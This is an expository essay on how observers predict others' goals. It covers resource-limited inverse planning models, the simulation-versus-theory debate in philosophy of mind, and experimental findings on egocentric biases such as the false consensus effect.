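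To predict an agent that acts from habit, the observer needs a record of what the agent usually does and some idea of when the habit will take over. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a commuter is acting from habit and will miss a new shortcut, and a 0.95 probability that a commuter who plans would take it. The predicted probability that the commuter takes the shortcut is then 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67. The observer may need a planner to estimate the 0.95, but not to predict that a commuter acting from habit will follow the old route.

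## How little planning can an observer do and still predict well?

Exact inverse planning requires the observer to compute a plan or policy for every goal it considers, and to recompute them all whenever the environment changes. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the computation as proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of possible goals, B is the search budget for each goal at each step, and T is the number of steps the observer watches. With three goals, a budget of 100 and ten steps, the observer does 3,000 units of search. With 400 goals it does 400,000, and if the agent could also hold any of 24 beliefs, it does 9.6 million. An observer can reduce this computation by considering fewer goals or beliefs, searching less for each one, or watching for less time.

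### Sampling a few plans

An observer can search less by imagining a few plans for each goal and counting how many include the action the agent took. At the fork in the maze, an agent that wants A goes around the wall with probability 0.731, and one that wants B does so with probability 0.018. If the observer imagines five plans for each goal, the probability that none of the plans for B goes around is 0.982⁵, or about 0.91. In that case, the observer estimates that an agent that wants B would never go around, and on seeing the agent do so becomes certain that it wants A.

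The exact posterior for A is 0.976, so the immediate error is small. But under Bayes' rule, a goal with zero probability stays at zero, so even if the agent later walks up to B and stops there, the observer will still be certain that it wants A. In the other 9% of cases, at least one of the five plans for B goes around, so the estimated probability of going around given B is at least 0.2, about eleven times too high. If four of the five plans for A also go around, the posterior for A is at most 0.8.

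Drawing more samples helps slowly. With 100 plans for B, there is still a 16% chance that none goes around, and it takes about 250 to bring this down to 1%. Calculating the exact answer would take far less work than that in such a small maze.

Smoothing takes less computation. The observer adds one imaginary plan of each kind to the count for each goal, so A's four out of five becomes five out of seven, and B's none out of five becomes one out of seven. The posterior for A is then 0.83, which is too cautious but lets the observer revise it later. However, the estimate for B now comes from the imaginary plan, not from anything the planner found. With so few samples, the observer cannot tell an unlikely action from an absurd one.

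### Letting the scene suggest goals

An observer can also save effort by planning only for goals that come to mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this with a version of the block-stacking task in which the agent could be spelling any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the scene, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words. At several points in each of eight scenes, 100 participants typed their guesses at the word and removed any they no longer believed.

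The model guesses words from the statistics of letter sequences. If the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", the model may propose "pink". It then plans how to spell each proposed word and weights the word by how well the agent's actions fit the plan, as in Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeping only a few words. If the agent next puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" loses most of its weight, because an agent spelling it would have to take the "t" off again. The weights also correct for how likely the model was to propose each word, so a word gains no advantage just from being a likely proposal.

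Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured fit by intersection over union, which divides the probability that two sets of guesses share by the total probability that either one covers. It is 1 for identical guesses and 0 for guesses with no word in common. They preferred it to correlation, which can be high just because both sets give hundreds of words zero probability.

| Method | Words it plans for at each step | Fit to people | Time per action |
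|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | All 145 to 807 | 0.31 | 7.3 s |
| Letter cues and planning | At most 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 s |
| Letter cues only | None | 0.30 | 0.0004 s |

When the participants were split into two halves, the halves matched each other at 0.44, so all three methods left something unexplained. The combined model also failed in some of the same ways as people. When the word was "chump", most participants did not think of it until the last step, and the model did not produce it until then either when it kept only two words. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier.

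Guessing from letters without any planning fitted people about as well as planning for every word did. The main evidence for planning comes from scenes like the one with "pink", where the letters suggest a word that the agent's actions have made unlikely. People and the combined model were considerably more accurate there than guesses from letter cues alone, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people use inverse planning. But an observer could also reject "pink" with the rule that an agent doesn't cover a letter it still needs, and they did not test such a rule. They also left out 175 of the 800 sets of responses because the participants had never changed their guesses or had only added to them. Some of these people had misunderstood the instructions, but others may have relied on their first guesses.

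### Preferring plans that are easy to predict

Even with few goals, there may be many ways to reach each one. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, describe a robot that collects three parts to make a key for either a green door or an orange one. Several copies of each part lie around the room. The robot takes a route slightly longer than it would need to collect the orange parts, so full inverse planning favours the green door. Nakahashi and Yamada expect that many people won't notice the shorter route and so will say orange.

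Their model adds a bias towards predictable plans. Full inverse planning uses the probability of the agent's actions under each plan. The biased model instead uses how strongly the actions so far suggest each plan, and gives more weight to plans with little left to carry out.

In the experiment, 47 people in Japan watched an agent collect some of the parts for an item and rated four candidates for what it was making. The ratings correlated at 0.916 with the biased model and 0.765 with full inverse planning. Full inverse planning also fitted worse when the agent had more parts left to collect, while the biased model's fit did not decline. Nakahashi and Yamada used only nine scenes, which they designed so that the two models would make different predictions. Full inverse planning fitted some participants better, so people may differ in how many plans they consider.

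Nakahashi and Yamada attribute the bias to people considering only a few plans. Their model reproduces the errors such an observer would make, but it still adds up every plan for every goal and calculates the length of each, so it saves no computation.

### Starting with a simple agent

Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, reduce the number of beliefs that the observer considers. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Pöppel and Kopp tested models on what people did, rather than on what observers predicted they would do. They recruited 122 people to find their way out of mazes and recorded 687 complete paths. Participants sometimes saw the whole maze and their exit, sometimes saw four exits without knowing which was theirs, and sometimes saw only the area within three squares of them.

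The full model allows for four goals, 24 beliefs about which exit is where, and two beliefs about the walls, which makes 192 combinations. Three simpler models each assume that the agent knows some or all of these things. A switching program starts with the simplest, in which the agent knows everything and only its goal is uncertain. After each action, the program calculates the action's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the current model gave it, and adds this to a running total. An action with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.05 adds about 3. When the total passes a threshold, the program tests all three simple models on the path so far and continues with the best one.

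The switching program's average surprise per path was 34.2, compared with 43.7 for the full model, and it took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 33.2. The full model did worse partly because it spread its predictions over many possibilities. When people could see the exits but not which was theirs, the two scored almost the same, 48.8 and 48.9. The switching program may also have benefited from hindsight. Its final score equals that of whichever model it ends up using, which suggests that the score includes the new model's predictions for actions the program had already seen.

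All of these models use the remaining distance to an exit to predict the next step, so they all need a planner. The 24 arrangements of exits use the same four locations, so an observer who has worked out the distances to them can consider every arrangement without further search. Most of the saving therefore comes from comparing fewer combinations of goals and beliefs, not from planning fewer routes.

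### Deciding when to watch

An observer may also stop watching once further actions are unlikely to reveal anything useful. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* tested this with a treasure hunt. Players need an amulet to pass a coloured barrier, but they don't know which of several wizards has it. Another agent knows, but it may be after a different treasure. At each step, the player can watch that agent move for a small penalty or move themselves for a larger one.

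Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player would lose 40 points by searching alone. The other agent is equally likely to need the same amulet or not to need it. If it does, the player will lose 4 points watching until the right wizard is clear, then 25 more. If it doesn't, the player will lose 2 points finding that out, then still lose 40. The expected loss from watching is 0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × 42 = 35.5 points, so the player should watch. If the player would lose only 30 points by searching alone, the expected loss from watching would be 30.5, and the player should search without watching.

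The study recruited 222 people and used 54 scenes. The number of steps people watched correlated at 0.83 with the model's predictions. In one maze, adding two wizards raised the average from 2.9 steps to 7, because it took longer to tell which wizard the agent was heading for.

A larger study, *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), recruited 321 people for four experiments, some with two agents to choose from. The full model's predictions correlated with people's responses at 0.90 to 0.95, with every parameter fixed in advance. When one agent was an expert and the other a novice, people sometimes preferred to watch the novice, for instance when there were few wizards and the novice was about to try one. A version of the model that weighed costs without considering the agents' goals fitted much worse. People watched somewhat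 more than the full model predicted, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

This reduces how much the model watches, but not how much it plans. To decide whether another step is worth watching, the model has to predict the agent's future path for every combination of goal and amulet location, then work out how long the player's own trip would be afterwards. Ying and colleagues ran the inverse planning before the simulated game began and stored the results, but a person seeing the map for the first time has no stored results to use.

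### Simplifying the task itself

Research on how people handle their own tasks suggests how an observer might plan with less effort, although most of it doesn't test how people understand other minds. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that starts with an almost empty map and finds a path using the same kind of noisy search as Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It then follows the path in simulation, checking the real scene one step ahead. If a wall is in the way, it adds the wall to its map and searches again. It may also drop walls from the map that it hasn't needed for a while.

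Chen and colleagues compared this just-in-time model with one that chooses the most useful set of walls for planning, which requires evaluating many sets. They used data from experiments by Ho and others (2022). In two of these, people planned a route through a maze whose walls stayed hidden until the person moved the mouse over them. The just-in-time model's predictions of which walls people would uncover correlated with their behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the alternative. The two models' correlations were much closer in a test of people's memory for the walls, at 0.95 and 0.93.

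An observer could use the same method at the fork. To predict an agent that wants B, the observer would imagine it walking straight to the gap and then check whether the gap is open. The observer would add the bricks and look for another route only if the gap is bricked up, and would leave the rest of the maze out of the calculation. Chen and colleagues did not test whether people predict others in this way.

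Research on unfamiliar games comes closer to prediction. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 121 variants of noughts and crosses with over 1,000 participants. Its model looks only one move ahead, scores each move by how much it helps the player or blocks the opponent, and then chooses a move using a softmax. An earlier version of the model, in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024), adds 2³ = 8 to a move's score for making three in a row and 2^2.5, or about 5.7, for blocking the opponent's three.

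To judge whether a game is fair, the 2025 model plays about six games against itself and averages the results. It accounted for 81% of the variation in the judgements of 238 people who had read the rules but never played. A model that searched about five moves ahead, with a more sophisticated scoring rule, accounted for 65% while using about 500 times as many board evaluations. Random play accounted for 47%. In another of the studies, people watched a game they had never played and judged which moves other beginners were likely to make. Collins and colleagues report that the one-move model also generally captured these judgements.

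### A smaller planner, or none?

All of these models except the program that guesses words from letters alone still compute where an agent's actions would lead, so they shrink or redirect the planner without removing it. The one-move model is a borderline case. To predict a single move, it applies a scoring rule only to the boards that could come next, which makes it close to a planner approximation. To judge fairness, it combines such moves into whole games and computes how they end.

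These smaller models fit well, which is evidence against the idea that people plan fully for every goal. The fits are weaker evidence that people do the planning these models still include, because most of the researchers started with a planner and cut it down rather than starting with simple rules and adding only what the data required.

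## Do people use their own planner or a theory of planning?

If people predict others by running a planner, even a small one, they could be running the planner they use for their own choices or a separate model of how people plan. Philosophers and psychologists had been arguing about a version of this question for more than twenty years when Baker and colleagues published their maze experiments.

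### Two accounts of predicting a choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of someone who wants a copy of The New York Times and believes a shop called News & Booze sells it. According to the theory account, an observer predicts that this person will go there by applying a general principle, usually without being aware of it. The principle is that if people want an outcome and believe an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to take that action.

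According to the simulation account, the observer imagines wanting the newspaper and believing that the shop sells it, and feeds these pretend states into her own decision-making system. The system runs "off-line", so it produces a decision to go to the shop but she doesn't act on it. She then attributes the decision to the other person. She doesn't need to know how desires and beliefs lead to decisions, because her own system already produces decisions from them.

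Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two methods to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer could calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or build a model of the plane and test it. An observer who simulates doesn't have to build a model, because her own mind serves as one.

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern simulation account in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman defended it in 1989 and in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006). In Goldman's version, the observer simulates a mental state, recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and then attributes it to the other person. Gordon thinks introspection is unnecessary. In a 1986 example, he imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks himself what to do now, and the answer comes to him as a decision would (quoted in Davies 1994, in *The Mental Simulation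 Debate*). To predict someone else, he would decide in the same way after adjusting for how that person differs from him.

Supporters of the theory account disagree about where the theory comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argue that children build it much as scientists do, by testing and revising hypotheses, while others think much of it is innate.

Both the theory and simulation accounts can explain why three-year-olds often fail to predict that a person will act on a false belief. Either the children's theory doesn't yet include false beliefs, or they can't yet imagine the world from a position so unlike their own. Gopnik and Wellman pointed out that children who make this mistake about others also misreport their own past false beliefs. This counts against the simulation account if people can observe their own mental states directly. Paul Harris replied that a child has to set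 aside her present belief to report a past one, as she does to report another person's. But some of these children correctly reported their past desires, which also required setting aside their present ones. Davies found the evidence from children inconclusive.

Neither account requires a planner. The principle about newspapers and shops predicts that the person will go to the shop, but not which route they will take. A theory that predicts the route could include a route-finding procedure, which would be an internal planner, or a few rules of thumb. Similarly, an observer who simulates could get the route from her own planner, or from habit if she walks to that shop every week.

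### Why inverse planning fits both

Inverse planning requires the probability of each action given each goal. An observer could get these probabilities from a model of how agents in general behave, or from her own planning system by pretending to have each goal in turn. The rest of the calculation is the same either way.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge this. They aimed partly to formalise people's intuitive theory of mind, and one of them, Rebecca Saxe, had argued for the theory account in 2005. But they say that their models make sense under either account. If people use a theory, they explicitly assume that agents are rational. If people simulate, the assumption is implicit and holds only to the extent that their own planning is rational.

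### Gordon's case for reuse

In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon argues that people reuse their own planners. He calls the use of a theory of planning "inverse plan-theorizing" and says it isn't really inverse planning, because it doesn't use the observer's own ability to plan. In his account, the system that turns the observer's beliefs and desires into actions also tests which beliefs and desires would have produced the agent's action.

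Gordon's main argument for the view that people use their own planner is that it saves effort. Otherwise, a person who already has a planner would have to acquire, store and consult a second, information-rich model of how planners work. Gordon also thinks observers save effort on the planner's inputs. When an observer stops planning her own walk and starts explaining someone else's, her planner already contains her own beliefs and desires. Gordon proposes that she keeps them by default and changes only what she needs to. If she cleared them all, she would lose useful information. When a stranger steps around a puddle, for example, her own view of the puddle and dislike of wet feet explain the step at once. But she has to be able to change them to understand anyone who differs from her.

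He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a prediction of the next and stores only the differences. In what he calls agent-neutral coding, the brain represents the puddle once, without marking whether the observer or the stranger believes it is there. The observer can then use the same representation to plan their own steps and to explain the stranger's.

Suppose an observer expects a man looking at his phone to walk around a puddle, but he walks straight into it. To explain this, she removes the puddle from the inputs she uses to plan for him and keeps the rest. Walking straight on is then a sensible plan for someone who hasn't noticed the puddle. Observers can also correct the inputs in advance by allowing for what someone can see from where they are standing, and they may have ready-made adjustments for people they know well. They normally leave out some inputs,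 such as their own pain.

As support, Gordon observes that people usually say someone stepped aside because there was a puddle. Saying that he stepped aside because he believed there was a puddle suggests that something was wrong with the simpler explanation. This is evidence that people treat facts as shared by default, but the default doesn't require people to reuse their own planner. A theory of planning could also assume that agents know what is in front of them, as the original maze model does.

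Gordon also draws on the comparison between inverse planning and vision as inverse graphics. Inverse graphics reverses the physical process that forms an image, so he thinks inverse planning should reverse the process that produces an action, not a theory of that process. But images are formed by light bouncing off objects, which happens outside the brain, so a visual system that works by inverse graphics must use an internal model of that process. The analogy therefore supports a separate model of planning at least as well as it supports reusing one's own planner.

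The argument from saved effort is stronger, but Gordon relies on it too heavily when he concludes that people probably have such an economical system. Reusing a planner saves storage, but it may take more work at the time of prediction than applying a rule such as "people avoid puddles". Gordon suspects that people get such rules by projecting their own desires. He adds that he has no rule for predicting whether a sprinter will run around a puddle in the middle of a hundred-metre race, so he has to weigh his own desires to win and to stay dry. That is a good reason to keep a planner for unusual cases, but the rule would still be enough to predict what people do in most cases.

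If people use a single planner both to plan their own actions and to interpret others', they may also do both less well. Gordon assumes that people can do the two at the same time, since otherwise they would have to stop moving to understand anyone. He cites evidence that watching another person's movement interferes with one's own, especially when the observed movement is directed at a visible goal, and he takes this as a sign that the two tasks compete for the same resources.

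### What the corrections require

An observer who uses her own planner to predict someone else has to know which of its inputs to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an observer who thinks candidate A is the obvious choice in an election, but who recalls things an acquaintance has said, or how he dresses and eats, and wonders whether he will choose B. According to the simulation account, she tries to take on these characteristics as an actor would and sees whom she would vote for. But she still has to judge which characteristics matter and what they suggest about his politics, which seems to take the general knowledge about people that the theory account describes. She also has to keep her own preference for A out of the decision. This is difficult, so the simulation account predicts egocentric errors, in which people attribute their own beliefs or preferences to others.

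Heal accepts that simulation has limits. If an observer knows that a man wants sushi and that he believes he can order it from a certain restaurant, she can simulate his decision to call. If she knows only that he has taken a certain drug, imagining his situation won't tell her how the drug will affect him, so she needs information about it. Heal therefore restricts simulation to cases where some thoughts lead rationally to others. Many philosophers and psychologists now favour hybrid accounts that combine simulation and theory.

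Reusing one's own planner to predict an agent is harder when the agent plans badly than when it has false beliefs or unusual desires. A chess expert can't predict a beginner's mistakes just by changing her planner's inputs, because the two players search differently. Goldman said that a simulation can be accurate without a theory if the observer's process and starting states are relevantly similar to the agent's, but here the processes differ. The expert could still reuse her planner by cutting its search short, but she would need to know roughly how far ahead beginners look.

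### When does a planner count as a theory?

Some philosophers have argued that the two accounts are not really different. Daniel Dennett pointed out that if he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines will depend on his knowledge of physics. He saw no reason why imagining someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people differ from bridges because an observer can run in her own mind the kind of process that runs in another person's, without knowing how it works. Frank Jackson objected in 1999 that she must at least assume that other people are similar to her, which is already a small theory. But if people are in fact similar, a simulation can work even if the observer never considers whether they are.

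A more serious problem comes from the idea of tacit knowledge. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, uses Davies's account of it. A person tacitly knows a theory if each of its principles has a corresponding part inside the person, and these parts cause conclusions in the same pattern in which the principles imply them. Heal imagines someone who predicts other people's heart rates by experimenting on a spare heart. To predict the heart rate of a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, this person gives the spare heart a matching input and reads off 120 beats per minute. If the spare heart's muscle weakened, every prediction that depended on the muscle would change, as if someone had altered one principle in a textbook. By Davies's definition, the spare heart is a tacit theory of hearts.

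The same reasoning applies to planners. If a planner's penalty for diagonal steps increased, all its predictions about diagonal routes would change together, as they would if someone revised a principle about how much agents dislike diagonals. An observer who uses her own planner would therefore have a tacit theory of planning.

Davies tries to preserve the distinction by looking at what the observer imagines. If she imagines that the shop sells newspapers, she is thinking about the shop, but if she imagines "I believe that the shop sells newspapers", she is thinking about a mind, and a process that links such thoughts could embody a psychological theory. Heal answers that the observer starts with a thought about another person's beliefs and ends with one about that person's action, whatever she imagines in between.

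According to Stich and Nichols, the theory account is right only if people predict others with a theory stored outside the system they use for their own practical reasoning. A second copy of the same theory, kept for predicting others, would support the theory account. Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind depends on where the information is stored. But location does matter to whether people reuse their own planner, since using a separate copy would not be reuse. The collapse argument shows that "theory" can be a very broad term, but it doesn't remove this difference.

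### Comparing observers with their own plans

Baker and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish the accounts experimentally. Researchers would measure how people plan in a situation, apply Bayes' rule to the resulting policies, and test whether the result predicts how the same people interpret other agents in that situation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann and Ben each walk through the maze many times. When their goal is A, both go around the wall 73% of the time. When their goal is B, Ben goes around only 2% of the time, but Ann dislikes narrow gaps and goes around 40% of the time. They then see an alien go around the wall and judge whether its goal is A or B, starting from equal priors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goal is A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.02), or about 0.97, under Ben's policy and 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.40), or about 0.65, under Ann's. If Ann and Ben use their own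 planners without correcting them, their judgements should differ by about this much. If they share a theory that agents take efficient routes, both should be nearly certain that the alien wants A.

The test depends on these differences, because if everyone plans almost perfectly, their own policies and a theory of rational planning will give the same predictions. Averaging across observers could also hide the differences. Pöppel and Kopp recorded how people found their way out of mazes, and Baker and colleagues recorded how people judged other agents' goals in mazes, but the test needs both kinds of data from the same people.

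Either result would leave some doubt. Ann might reuse her planner but correct for her dislike of narrow gaps because she knows most people don't mind them, in which case she would agree with Ben. Or she might have built her theory of other people partly by watching herself, so that it included her own dislike of gaps. Her judgements would then match her behaviour even though she wasn't reusing her planner.

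Researchers could measure features of planning that people are unlikely to know about or correct for, such as how many steps ahead they search. If people who overlook long routes in their own mazes also overlook them when judging others, a shared planner would explain both, but so could a general limit on memory, so researchers would have to measure memory separately. They could also train people to find longer routes, without giving them information about other agents, and see whether their judgements of others change.

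### Evidence from brain imaging

If people reuse their own decision-making system, brain areas that are active when they consider their own choices and preferences should also be active when they consider other people's. In a series of studies by Tamir and Mitchell (2010), which Gordon discusses, participants judged the preferences of strangers they knew almost nothing about, such as whether a stranger would enjoy winter sports or fear speaking in public. The medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain near the midline, responded more strongly the more a participant's answer for the stranger differed from their answer for themselves.

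This fits the idea that people start from their own preferences and then adjust. In a review, Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013) described the participants as assuming that strangers would share their preferences. Gordon thinks this assumption is unnecessary, because people who reuse their own planner will start from their own preferences unless something changes them.

The result suggests that people's own preferences play some part when they judge a stranger's, but it doesn't show at what stage. A participant might start from her own love of skiing and adjust downward. Or she might first estimate from general knowledge how many people like skiing, and only then notice how far the estimate is from her own view. Either process could produce a stronger response when her answers for herself and the stranger are far apart. The task also didn't require planning, since participants didn't have to work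 out a sequence of actions.

A brain area that was active both when people planned their own routes and when they predicted someone else's might still contain separate groups of cells for the two tasks, or it might do something both tasks need, such as comparing values. Stronger evidence that people use their own planner to predict others would come from disrupting the area and finding that people made matching errors in their own routes and their predictions of others', but still did well on equally difficult tasks that involved no planning.

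## What do egocentric errors show about how people predict others?

The simulation account predicts egocentric errors because an observer who simulates has to keep her own beliefs and preferences out of the calculation, and she may fail. Goldman calls keeping them out "quarantine". He argues that people probably simulate, because their own knowledge and desires do leak into their predictions. The strength of this argument depends on whether people would make fewer of these errors if they predicted others in some other way.

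### How much leaks in

The best-documented egocentric error is the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who choose differently. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave 320 students one of four short stories. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like the shop, then reveals that a crew filmed your praise and asks you to sign a release so he can use it in an advertisement. Students who read this story estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said whether they would sign themselves. On average, those who would sign estimated 75.6%, and those who would refuse estimated 57.3%.

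To check that this held for real choices, Ross and colleagues asked 80 other students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. Exactly half of those asked to wear the "Repent" board agreed. Those who agreed thought that 63.5% of students would, and those who refused thought that 23.3% would.

Four decades later, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments with people from 36 countries and territories. Most of the effects shrank, and only about half were statistically significant in the original direction. False consensus replicated very well. In the story about a driver who can pay a speeding fine or contest it in court, the effect was slightly larger than in 1977.

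| Choice | Participants | Estimate by those who would | Estimate by those who would not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release, 1977 | 80 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18 |
| Sign the release, 2018 | 7,205 | 69.2% | 43.4% | 26 |
| Pay the fine, 1977 | 80 | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20 |
| Pay the fine, 2018 | 7,827 | 72.5% | 48.8% | 24 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" | 40 | 60.8% | 43.3% | 18 |
| Wear "Repent" | 40 | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40 |

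The effect also changes how people explain actions, because an observer who thinks an action is unusual will look for something unusual in the person who did it. Students who refused to wear the board drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than about that of someone who refused. Students who agreed drew roughly equally strong conclusions about both.

People's own knowledge also biases their predictions of others. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the "curse of knowledge" in 1989. In their experiments, people who knew how much companies had earned could not ignore this when predicting the forecasts of people who did not know. Trading in an experimental market cut the bias by about half. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) found a similar bias in a task about a girl whose violin is moved while she is away. Participants who knew the violin's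 new location thought she was more likely to look there than other participants did, provided they could think of a reason why she might. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the task with many more people and found a much smaller effect.

The evidence on bodily states is less settled. Gordon thinks that people learn to leave their own hunger out of their predictions, as they do with pain. But people do not always leave out their own thirst. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) found that people who had just exercised were more likely than people about to exercise to think that lost hikers would be bothered by thirst.

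Nicholas Epley and others (2004) proposed that people start from their own view and adjust it in steps until they reach an answer that seems plausible. In their experiments, participants took longer to say that someone else would see things differently than to say the person would see them the same way. Participants' answers were more egocentric when they had to hurry and less so when they were paid for accuracy.

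Adjustment of this kind can leave two people with different estimates even if they agree about what is plausible. Suppose both think that between 45% and 65% of students would sign the release. One, who would sign, starts at 90% and comes down until she reaches 65%. The other, who would refuse, starts at 10% and goes up until he reaches 45%. Their estimates differ by 20 points, although each only used their own choice as a starting point and neither imagined being another student at the supermarket.

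### One's own choice as evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that the gap need not be an error. A person's own choice is one observation of how people choose, and someone with little other information should use it.

Suppose a student has no idea what share *p* of her peers would sign the release, so every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Before she considers her own choice, her best estimate is 1/2. She then finds that she would sign. If she treats herself as a randomly chosen student, the likelihood of this observation is *p*. Bayes' rule weights each value of *p* by that likelihood, which gives a new estimate of

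∫ p × p dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, a student who would refuse should estimate 1/3. The two students differ by 33 points although both have reasoned correctly from what they know.

Most of the gaps in the table are smaller than this standard predicts, which is reasonable because students know something about their peers before they consider their own choice. If this earlier knowledge is equivalent to *m* observations, the gap should be 1/(*m* + 1). Complete ignorance, in the sense used above, counts as two observations and gives a gap of 33 points, while a gap of 26 points corresponds to about three observations. Only the "Repent" board produced a gap above 33 points. With 20 people on each side, the margin of error for that gap is about 14 points, so it is also consistent with Dawes's figure.

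The calculation also applies to traits that nobody could predict by simulating a decision. Ross and colleagues had another 80 students describe themselves and estimate how common each answer was among college students. Brown-eyed students estimated that 58.3% had brown eyes, while blue-eyed students estimated 54.5%. First-born students estimated that 42.2% were first-born, while the others estimated 37.1%. These gaps are small, and some may be due to chance. The gap was much wider for a forecast about the Supreme Court. Students who expected a woman to join it within ten years estimated that 63.3% of students shared that view, while those who didn't expect it estimated 34.6%. A simulationist could say that people simulate opinions but not eye colour. Dawes's reasoning also implies a wider gap for the forecast, because students see other people's eyes every day but rarely hear their forecasts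 about the Supreme Court.

Dawes's reply works less well when people have been told what others chose. A student who knows the choices of 20 randomly selected peers should give her own choice the same weight as any one of theirs. The gap between the estimates of those who would sign and those who would refuse should then fall to 1/23, or about 4 percentage points. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect*, a summary of the research, describes the effect as reliable across 115 hypothesis tests and as persisting after people receive accurate information about others. If so, people give their own choice more weight than Dawes's calculation allows. They might do this because they simulate others, because they find their own reasons more convincing than a statistic, or because they start from their own answer and adjust too little.

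### Errors a simulator should not make

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, used people's mistakes to argue for the opposite conclusion, comparing predictions about minds with predictions about objects. When people draw the path of an inner tube leaving a spiral waterslide, many continue the curve, although the tube would fly straight as seen from above. Almost nobody bends the path the other way. Someone who tested a scale model of the slide might misjudge the landing point, but the errors would fall on both sides. An error that always goes in one direction suggests a false theory of motion.

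Children make a similar one-sided error about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of two dishes, one holding red and green beads and the other only yellow ones. Someone moved a bead from the first dish into a bag, and only the child knew it was green. Most children, when asked, said the adult thought the bead was red. Saxe argues that a child who simulated well would say the adult did not know, and one who failed to set aside her own knowledge would say green. The answer "red" fits a false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

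She adds that three-year-olds do not understand which sense provides which information. In one study, children looked at pairs of objects without touching them and touched them without looking. They then judged whether a puppet could tell, for example, that water was warm just by feeling it. The three-year-olds did no better than chance, although they had just tried both methods themselves.

Adults sometimes expect others to behave better than they do, and sometimes worse. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 participants followed orders to give what they believed was the strongest electric shock available. Fourteen psychology students who had read a detailed description predicted that between 0 and 3% would do so. In a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, married people rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage. They tended to claim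 responsibility for both about equally, but expected their spouse to claim more for the good events and less for the bad ones. They would not have expected this if they had simulated their spouse by assuming the spouse would answer as they did.

Simulationists usually reply that the observer put the wrong inputs into the simulation. Saxe accepts this explanation for the curse of knowledge, where observers have clearly failed to exclude something they know. For the other errors, she says, simulationists must explain why the inputs are wrong in that particular way.

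Short and Riggs (2016) try to do so in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*. They suggest that observers leave out the other person's biases because they do not share that person's emotions. Milgram's students sat calmly with a written description, while the participants had a man in a white coat telling them to continue. Short and Riggs add that an observer may reason slowly and carefully about a decision that the other person makes quickly. For the beads, they propose that a child simulates the adult by suppressing the fact that the bead is green. A child with limited mental control then also suppresses "green" as a possible answer, leaving only "red".

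The account of Milgram's experiment is plausible, though even people who watched the sessions through a one-way mirror were surprised by how far participants went. The account of the beads and the false rule explain the result equally well. Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by testing whether children who are better at suppressing answers in unrelated games make the error less often.

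The results for married couples are harder to explain. According to Short and Riggs, people claim too much responsibility for good and bad events alike because they remember their own actions best, and observers fail to simulate this effect of memory. That could explain why observers underestimated how much blame people would take, but not why they expected people to take less blame than credit. Kruger and Gilovich also asked students who did not know the couples to make the same predictions. The students expected even more self-serving answers, and when asked for their reasons, 83% said of at least one activity that people would want to look good. Their predictions followed this theory of how people behave.

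### Lottery tickets and mugs

Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, treat the theory and simulation accounts as mutually exclusive and the only plausible ones, so an argument against one supports the other. Two of the cases their side of the debate has used involve people's strange attachment to things they own. In an experiment by Ellen Langer (1975), some office workers chose their own one-dollar lottery ticket and others were handed one. When later asked for a selling price, those who had chosen their ticket wanted over four times as much on average. The other case is the endowment effect, in which people who have just been given a mug ask about twice as much for it as people without one will pay.

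Few people who hear about these experiments expect such large differences. The argument is that if they simulated the owners with their own decision-making systems, they would feel the same attachment and predict the higher prices. The reply that the simulation receives the wrong inputs is fairly convincing here. Reading that someone owns a mug is not much like holding one, and whatever makes owners value their mugs may not respond to an imagined mug.

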